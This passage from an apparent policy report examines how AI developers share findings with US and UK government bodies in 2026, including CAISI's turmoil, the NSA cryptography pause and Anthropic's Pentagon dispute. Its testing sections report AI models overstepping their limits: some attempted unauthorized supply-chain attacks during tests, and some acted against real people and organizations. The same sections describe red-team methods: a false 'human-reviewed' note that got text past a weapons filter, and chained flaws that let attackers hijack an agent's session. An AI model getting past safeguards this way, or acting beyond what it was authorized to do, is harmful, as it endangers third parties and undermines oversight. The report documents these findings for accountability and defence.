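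The June 2026 count is weak evidence of how those decisions will go. Organizations that joined individually before September 2025 got 18 months of membership for the price of 12, so the earliest of them don't face a renewal bill until the end of December 2026. Texas's statewide membership, which made more than 6,000 bodies eligible, ran only through November 2026, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. Gilligan has also declined to say how long CIS will keep subsidizing the center.

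### The CVE scare and departures from CISA

A funding scare can do damage even if the money arrives in time. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that the researcher who found it, the company that fixes it and the hospital that installs the fix all know they are talking about the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs the program under a contract with CISA. In April 2025, CISA extended that contract about a day before it would have expired.

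The catalog kept running with the same staff, data and routines, but its users had learned how close it could come to stopping. The episode prompted a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026). Officials warned in August 2026 that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt, as DiMolfetta reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Their concern is reasonable because the number of flaws is surging and the program will have to change to keep up. A law would still make it harder for an agency to let the program lapse through neglect, although Congress would have to keep funding it.

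In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Outside experts were skeptical, according to Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026), partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement. A month later, Lindsey Cerkovnik, the agency's vulnerability response chief, was preparing to leave, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026).

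Officials change jobs under every administration, but Cerkovnik left CISA after many others had, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the agency as dramatically smaller than before. CISA's plan to hire about 250 people should help with the workload, but the new staff won't have their predecessors' contacts. Turnover at CAISI creates the same problem for AI developers. A company can always report an urgent flaw to CISA's public address, but it may be slower to send the details to someone it has never dealt with.

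## AI safety institutes as recipients of developers' findings

Members of an ISAC report what they have already found, whereas a developer working with an AI safety institute mostly gives it a model to test. The institute's staff then produce findings that the developer may not have had. The institute therefore needs skilled testers and early access to the model, and the developer has to trust it with a product that may still be secret.

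### How an institute gets its information

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to plan an attack, testers learn little about whether it could, and a criminal might get past the refusal with a jailbreak. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. CAISI then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change.

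In 2025, this process led to several fixes. CyberScoop reported that CAISI's work with OpenAI uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because other defenses blocked them, but CAISI's testers then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. OpenAI said the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. The company fixed the problem within one business day.

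Anthropic let CAISI and UK AISI attack the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the text could get it past a filter. They also built a jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

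These results are return information, the R in the sharing inequality. Private security firms sell some of the same work, but Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise needed to test for national security risks as "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft had just signed agreements with both governments, so it had a reason to speak well of them. Still, a company can't easily hire someone who knows what an intelligence agency has recently learned about foreign hackers.

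### Confidentiality and exit

A company lending out an unreleased model will want to know who can see the results and how it can leave the arrangement. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements covers neither point, and NIST doesn't appear to have published the text of any agreement with a frontier developer. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a company can veto a report about its model, how much notice either side must give before leaving, or what happens to the results if a company leaves. The last point may matter most to the company, since officials will still know what they learned.

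Developers' findings have some legal protection even without a contract. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authorization, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from people who request records. The current administration is also willing to fight such requests, which might reassure a developer that fears leaks. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework after a nonprofit sued for them.

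A new administration can also ask for new terms. CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted, though the public can't see what either company gained or gave up.

### A year and a half of changes at CAISI

| Date | What happened |
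|---|---|
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaces the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements, and the Commerce Department removes a section about them from its website |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading models |
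| July 2026 | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after about three months |
| By November 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI, and officials there are asked to report informally to a White House office |

*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 2025 renaming as a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The change seems to have caused developers few problems. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI, and both described the fixes publicly that September.

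The changes of 2026 did more damage to the center's continuity. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. Since Fall left, the head of NIST has also been acting director. There was more stability below that level, where Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. A developer's engineers probably deal more with people like him than with the director, so losing experienced testers would hurt more than losing another director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) mentions departures but doesn't give a number.

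The order to stop publishing applied to reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the order. News of the halt came a week after President Trump signed the executive order on classified cyber tests. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

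The center was most recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). Nothing suggests that the new name affected the center's tests.

CAISI gets $10 million a year for this work. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at closer to $15 million, because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Either amount is tiny compared with what the companies CAISI tests spend.

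### What developers did in response

These changes do not seem to have frightened developers away, since none is known to have dropped its agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs after the White House had removed Burns. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reports. OpenAI's request may be partly self-interested, since a federal tester with no power to block a release constrains developers less than a regulator would.

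The May agreements came before the June order, so they can't show how developers reacted to it. More useful evidence comes from July, when two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it always had.

CAISI also published a joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on July 23. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes comparisons with US models that the testers ran with safeguards disabled. Customers can't normally disable those safeguards, so US developers had almost certainly helped at least one of the institutes, though they may have done so before the June order.

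Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model in a document called a model card. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have found flaws that the companies fixed without naming it or that nobody was allowed to mention. The cards show that CAISI received less public credit, which is weak evidence that it received less access.

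An agreement can also stay in force while becoming less useful. A developer could hand over a model three days before release instead of thirty, or answer testers' questions more slowly, and outsiders would see no change. Companies may also have stayed for reasons other than the value of the tests, since the department that contains CAISI can restrict their products and few would want to offend it.

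On balance, the evidence doesn't show that developers shared less with the US government. It can't rule out a moderate decline.

### Less public knowledge

Developers could still give CAISI their models and hear the results after the June order, but the order kept those results from everyone else, such as hospitals and rival developers.

It is hard to say how much the public lost, because CAISI published few results of this kind even before the order. CAISI and UK AISI released test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 a month later. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it seems to have published no other full assessment of a US model. The order may have turned its normal practice of not publishing results into a rule.

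NIST lists several items that the center published after June, including assessments of three Chinese models and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. ABC News therefore goes too far in reporting that the center has stopped publishing its research. The center is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as build a weapon.

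The reports on Chinese models also contain a little information about American ones. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes used the same 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The institutes didn't name those US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated a month after the June order, names two US models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only as older models that GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up with.

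A hospital can learn from these reports that the best American models are dangerous in the wrong hands, but not which new model crossed an important threshold last week or what kind of network that model could break into.

Timing matters because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind closed ones. In a study published in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A result on a closed US model is therefore an early warning of what attackers may be able to run half a year later on their own machines, where no developer can ban their accounts. Defenders who don't hear of the result have less time to prepare.

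Security is a good reason to leave methods out of a report, but a weak reason to withhold a score. Attackers could use a detailed report to learn which methods work, and a foreign government could use it to learn how far American companies have progressed. But an attacker gains little from knowing that a model reached step 28 of a simulated attack. The British institute tests many of the same companies' models and still publishes results.

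### The British institute

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before its American counterpart also changed its name. British ministers said the UK institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its later work has been broader, including studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and whether they flatter their users.

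| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | A small team | More than three times as many |
| Can order a developer to change a model | No | No |
| Full public reports on new US models | Apparently none since 2024 | Several in 2026 |
| Flaws credited to it in the GPT-5.6 and Mythos/Fable cards | None | Several |

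ABC News says the UK institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer says almost six times because it includes the loan in CAISI's budget. Both estimates imply British funding of $80 million to $90 million a year.

UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere signed broader memoranda with the British government that include promises to work with UK AISI. Microsoft signed agreements with UK AISI and CAISI at the same time.

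Several of these companies have let UK AISI publish unflattering results. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. UK AISI could hardly have run those tests without OpenAI's cooperation, so the September report doesn't seem to have damaged the relationship.

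The December test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. UK AISI designed it to be secure, whereas earlier test networks contained a deliberate route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack, but probably still vulnerable.

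OpenAI had already disclosed Astra's hacking ability, but a company may exaggerate or play down the danger of its own product. The British test gave defenders an independent result, and within a day of its publication the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organizations to reassess their resilience in response.

Developers seem willing to work with a government tester that publishes, provided it gives them useful results. UK AISI publishes, and it appears to be gaining partners. The comparison with the US is imperfect because most of the developers UK AISI tests are American, and the British government has much less power over their business than the US government does, so they have less to fear from what it learns. They may also negotiate over what goes into a report.

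An institute with a larger budget can still be risky to share with. On August 4, 2026, UK AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack. UK AISI changed its testing rules, then published accounts of its new security measures and the causes of the model's behavior. A developer that lends out a model without safeguards now has to consider that the tester might lose control of it and that the victims might sue them both, which raises L, the expected loss from lawsuits. UK AISI's openness at least lets developers judge whether it has fixed the problem.

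American developers can't simply replace CAISI with UK AISI, because CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified US environments and it can bring in experts from across the US government. UK AISI can tell OpenAI that a model is dangerous, but it has no role in helping an American power company prepare for the danger.

### The international network

The two institutes have had their own agreement since April 2024, covering joint tests, shared research and access to models. Later that year, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping the word "safety".

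The network has kept working throughout CAISI's troubles. In 2025, members jointly tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. In July 2026, they met in Seoul to continue work on good testing practice. NIST has published the network's advice alongside its own, so the United States still took part in at least some of this work after CAISI's new mission began.

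Common testing methods are useful because a developer may get contradictory results about the same model if institutes in London and Seoul run the same test in different ways. But the network's public work is mostly about how to test, and the network doesn't appear to routinely pass developers' findings among its members. If a developer stopped giving models to CAISI, the network would have no right to demand them instead.

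Some members are also making bilateral arrangements. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. These arrangements could continue if the US government lost interest, although most frontier models would still be American.

### White House control

In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

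**Political interference.** Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement adds to the risk because no document sets out who may change a report, and a developer can't tell who will read its results. The fear is plausible because the White House had removed a director and helped to stop publication before the new reporting line became known, which also shows that it didn't need one to interfere.

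Others argue that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. It lacked influence before, and Transformer describes it as marginal to the decisions to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, but the outcome depended mostly on a contest among people with access to the president. If its results don't reach those people, CAISI can do little with what developers tell it.

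Britain offers some support for the second view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has kept publishing, so being close to the head of government is compatible with useful public work. But Leung's advisory role is public, whereas CAISI's new arrangement came to light only because former officials talked. A permanent director, a larger budget or permission to publish on American models would make the arrangement look better. By early November, the center had no permanent director, its allocation was still $10 million, and it had published no new assessment of an American model.

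### The bill to write CAISI into law

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

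The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Authorizing money only permits Congress to spend it, so the center could still receive $10 million.

A statute would make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to abolish the center, and it might help with hiring. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Giving the center a legal basis wouldn't oblige developers to hand over their models. It also wouldn't stop a White House from removing the center's director or telling the center not to publish, unless Congress added rules on those points.

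The committee also approved a bill requiring NIST to set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems, where researchers and developers could report vulnerabilities found outside CAISI's own tests. Any of these bills that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

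## Trust: what a developer expects the government to do with a finding

A statute could keep CAISI open, but a developer would still have to guess what officials would do with the findings it shared. Trust here means that the developer expects the recipient to protect a finding, use it for the stated purpose and return something useful.

Each part of that expectation affects a different term in the sharing inequality. D rises if the developer fears a leak, G rises if it fears that officials will use the report against it, and R falls if it doubts that anyone will reply. A slight loss of trust can change all three. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical hospital case now puts the chance of disclosure at 6% instead of 5%, the chance of government action at 1.3% instead of 1%, and the value of return information at $215,000 instead of $250,000. Those changes cost it $20,000, $30,000 and $35,000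 respectively, turning an $80,000 net gain from sharing into a $5,000 net loss.

Legal protection limits some of the harm after a recipient breaks trust. A company can use the 2015 sharing law to get a lawsuit dismissed, but not to make an analyst reply to its report, and it may spend months in court enforcing its rights.

Trusting an agency is also different from knowing someone who works there. An engineer may have known a CAISI tester for years and rightly believe she is honest, but the tester doesn't control who reads her results, especially now that her superiors report informally to a White House office. A company can trust an agency where it knows nobody, if that agency has handled other companies' reports well.

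### Evidence on why organizations share

The evidence from cybersecurity suggests that getting useful information back matters to companies at least as much as legal protection, though it rarely measures trust directly. Most of the non-federal participants in AIS, CISA's automated sharing service, left while the safe harbor was in force, so legal risk can't easily explain their departure. Distrust might explain it, but the auditors' survey may have missed it because people who had lost faith in AIS had little reason to respond. The 2002 survey found that many companies told nobody about security incidents, but this is just as hard to interpret because either distrust or free riding could explain their silence.

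Individual cases show the effect of broken trust more clearly. The security firm NGSS left CERT over a suspected leak to competitors. The oil and gas sector went silent after DHS closed CIPAC, but the cause is less clear because the sector lost its protected meetings at the same time. One firm and one sector are too few to support a general rule.

### The cryptography disclosures

Two events in 2026 tested AI developers' trust more directly. One began with a discovery about cryptography, which protects bank logins, private messages and software. It relies on mathematical problems that should be impractical to solve without the right key. Much of the web uses two methods, RSA and elliptic curves. Newer "post-quantum" methods use different mathematics and should withstand attacks by a future quantum computer.

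While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography now in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They believed they could plausibly break the internet's encryption with enough computing power, though they hadn't done so. Private conversations with the administration had been going on since the summer.

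The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times story recounted in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, adds that Google paused too. According to its anonymous sources, Google's research had nearly come to a standstill in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

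Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. That fear is reasonable, since a company that stops making discoveries leaves less for spies to steal.

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA also told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected, and all three welcomed it.

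Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously scheduled, but didn't mention a pause.

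They did, however, cite an argument against one. The day before, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which welcomed closer coordination between the labs and security agencies. Goldwasser accepts that a discoverer should disclose a dangerous weakness carefully, so that defenders have time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research gives them less reason to trust it. She adds that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If American labs stop, an adversary may find the same weakness while defenders know nothing about it.

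Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her essay discloses. Her argument is strongest if foreign researchers are close behind. If they are a year behind and could catch up only by stealing American work, a pause gives organizations some extra time to convert their systems. That may not be enough, because a June 2026 presidential order sets deadlines of 2030 or 2031 for converting the most important ones. Neither the NSA nor the labs have published evidence about how far ahead the American companies are.

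Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a different position from Goldwasser on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should choose how such research happens and "who sees what when". His company had just cited Goldwasser approvingly, but the two positions are compatible, because a company can believe that officials made a poor decision and still accept that it was theirs to make.

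The government did fairly well by the definition of trust above. The secret held for months, which suggests that officials protected the findings. The companies got a say in the timing of the announcement and guidance that they considered good news. It is less clear whether officials kept to the stated purpose. The labs said they look for weaknesses early to give defenders time, and the NSA's warning served that purpose. The pause may have served it too by keeping dangerous work away from thieves, but it also stopped the labs from finding more weaknesses.

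The NSA has since proposed rules that would further test the companies' trust. The rules could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings, though Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so a weakness that a lab wants fixed could be useful to another part of the agency. A lab that has to go to the NSA first would have to trust the agency to put repair ahead of spying.

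### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic disclosed the weaknesses during a legal fight with the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might compromise the systems that use them. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they couldn't do even unrelated business with it.

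*Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued in March. Anthropic also challenged a parallel designation, made under a different rule, in a separate case in Washington, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, by Judge Rita Lin | September 25, by a federal appeals court, 2 to 1 |
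| Winner | Anthropic | The Defense Department |
| Main reason | The department had punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses |
| Effect | Blocks the wider measures, but the department may stop buying Claude | The department may remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying after its later defeat that it was considering "further review". By late September, the company had protection from the broadest measures but had lost its defense work. Its partial victory took about six months, a long time for a smaller company to survive without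 government customers or the contractors that supply them.

The department acted after Anthropic refused its terms and criticized its position, not after it disclosed a finding, so the most direct lesson for other developers is that arguing with the Pentagon in public is risky. That risk falls outside G, the expected loss from government action, which counts only losses that follow from a disclosure. But a developer could reasonably infer that if officials will use national security powers to win a contract dispute, they might also use a safety report for something other than safety.

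Anthropic nevertheless kept sharing findings with other agencies. It isn't known to have dropped its testing agreement with CAISI, even though the government had told agencies to cut ties with the company. It reported the cryptographic weaknesses to both CAISI and the NSA, which is part of the department that had blacklisted it, and gave officials a separate set of cryptography results before publishing them on November 30. The designation didn't stop Anthropic from reporting serious findings, but outsiders can't tell whether the company reported fewer minor ones.

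### Whether adverse action deters disclosure

The claim that government action discourages later disclosure depends on four premises.

1. A developer reports a finding, and the government acts against the developer's interests because of it.
2. Developers learn of this and expect similar treatment for similar findings.
3. For some findings, the expected loss is larger than what they would gain by reporting.
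4. They can avoid the loss by keeping quiet.

If all four hold, officials will receive fewer findings.

Unlike the Defense Department's designation, the cryptography pause resulted from what the labs reported. The government's decision to take an Anthropic model offline might be a clearer example of punishing a developer for a finding, but CAISI's test results may have had little to do with that decision.

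Developers can react only to what they hear about. The pause stayed out of the press for weeks, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this kind of oversight hidden. A small developer might not know about these cases and share as freely as before. Once they leak, it may suspect there are many more. Developers may also see cryptography as an exception. Altman called encryption a "special case" because the government is so interested in it, and a company that agrees wouldn't expect a pause after reporting a jailbreak.

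The expected loss also has to be large enough to change a developer's decision to report. F, the value of a fix, was very large for the labs in the cryptography case because they use the same encryption as everyone else. They could upgrade their own servers, but they couldn't make their banks, suppliers and customers do the same. They would probably have reported the weaknesses even if they had expected a pause. The case is therefore a poor guide to findings that are barely worth reporting, where deterrence should have the most effect.

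Keeping quiet is also risky when competitors run similar tests. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, so if one had said nothing, the other's report could have exposed it. A developer that wants to avoid a pause is safer not running the test at all, since nobody can then accuse it of withholding a result. Skipping the test would do more damage than secrecy, because even the developer wouldn't know about the danger. There is no sign that either lab has done this, and both say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

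The labs were still working closely with the government in December, weeks after the pauses began. This is mild evidence that they weren't deterred from sharing findings, but it covers a short period in which they were discussing a finding they had already handed over. The number of future reports won't settle the question either, because a lab that has stopped looking for weaknesses at the NSA's request will report fewer of them, however much it trusts the agency.

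**Officials have to be able to act.** A warning is of little use otherwise, and an agency that ignored serious reports to keep developers happy would be failing at its job. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency receives 20 findings a year, each worth $10 million to the public. Acting on one serious warning prevents $100 million of harm but leads developers to withhold a tenth of their later findings. The public then loses $20 million a year, so acting is worthwhile unless the damage to trust lasts more than five years. Acting on a weakness in the encryption that protects most of the internet could prevent thousands of times more harm.

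This reply justifies acting against the danger, which may hurt the developer, but not punishing the developer for reporting it. Lin made a similar distinction when she let the Defense Department reject Claude but not use other powers against its maker. An agency could also limit the damage to trust by saying in advance which kinds of finding might lead to a pause or a delayed release. The White House has made that harder by not publishing its framework for testing AI models, so developers have to guess which findings might have those consequences.

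**Developers may share findings no matter what the government does.** They may want federal contracts, goodwill or technical help, and Anthropic's conduct is considerable evidence for this. Anthropic can't have reported the weaknesses only to keep its defense contracts, since the Pentagon was already removing Claude from its systems. But it did need the government's help to persuade thousands of organizations to change their encryption. Reporting the weaknesses was also a good way to show that it was protecting national security, which it had been accused of endangering.

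But a developer that shares mainly to please an agency will choose what to share accordingly. It has good reason to report a flaw it discovered in someone else's encryption, and much less reason to report that its own safeguards failed. A small company with no government contracts and no dispute to settle may see little benefit in reporting either. On this evidence, adverse action doesn't stop the largest developers from disclosing very serious findings. The deterrence argument remains plausible for routine and embarrassing findings, but neither case provides evidence about those.

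### Secrecy and the public's trust

The labs could trust the NSA with their findings partly because it kept them secret, but that secrecy also left everyone else unable to judge what the labs or the NSA had told them.

The agencies announced on December 2 that some encryption was weaker than people had thought, but they didn't say which kind. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and couldn't yet share all the details. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Yet the NSA's guidance suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the guidance that the problem might lie in a common type of elliptic curve. Rob Joyce, formerly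 of the NSA, said people were reading too much into it.

A hospital's IT manager who read all of this still wouldn't know which systems to replace first. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, expressed confidence in its post-quantum methods and urged a faster transition but named no vulnerable algorithm (NIST, 2026). The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian worries that panic will lead organizations to rush their upgrades and break important systems. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

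Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check whether "promptly" meant two days or two months. Outsiders also can't judge how close the labs came to breaking anything, and a company might exaggerate that to make its models seem more powerful.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it had been using them to read foreign messages, it would have had a reason unrelated to public safety to slow the labs down. There is no public evidence for this, and the NSA urged organizations to stop using the vulnerable methods, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep exploiting them. But many cryptographers distrust the agency and would find its reassurances more convincing if they came from NIST.

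Secret decisions are also harder to challenge. Anthropic could take the Defense Department to court because the department had designated it publicly, and the California case established that the government had retaliated. If officials had instead quietly delayed one of Anthropic's models and cited a classified test, the company might have had no practical way to contest the delay, and the public wouldn't have known there was anything to contest.

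Secrecy can also reduce developers' trust. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that the White House has disclosed too little about its voluntary review of AI models. He writes that this leaves even the frontier labs struggling to assess whether the review is rigorous or fair. He wants independent evaluators to play a larger role. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators the same access as employees and let them publish with limited redaction. Because AI companies have often paid the people who review them, Nguyen also wants the funding and terms disclosed.

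Anthropic's handling of its other cryptography results offers a model for outside checking. Before publishing them, the company showed them to independent cryptographers as well as to the government. Outside experts have since judged those results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, so they were much safer to publish than the secret weaknesses. Officials could still let a few independent experts examine the secret findings and say publicly whether the government's response fits the danger, without revealing the method. Soghoian wants cryptographers to have briefings and permission to talk, and he wants NIST, instead of the NSA, to speak for the government. Every additional person who knows the details makes a leak somewhat more likely, so developers might trust the government a little less, but that seems acceptable for a weakness that could affect almost everyone who uses the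 internet.

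## Replacement channels run by government and industry

Since March 2025, officials and AI companies have announced eight arrangements that could partly replace the lost or weakened channels. Several are only plans or regular meetings, so a developer with an urgent finding could send it to fewer than eight of them.

### The AI-ISAC and the case against it

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for DHS to set up an AI-ISAC with CAISI and the national cyber director's office. Other ISACs serve a sector, such as water or finance, whereas this one would serve everyone worried about AI. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to use it to share information about threats with each other and to brief the government. Agencies could then alert a hospital to a new kind of phishing attack, or to a flaw in a model it uses.

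In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said a "pre-decisional" draft memo on the AI-ISAC was still circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The center doesn't appear to have opened since. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to design the center well enough that industry wouldn't later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". By August, more than 120 technology organizations were planning their own exchange, and the delay may have encouraged them.

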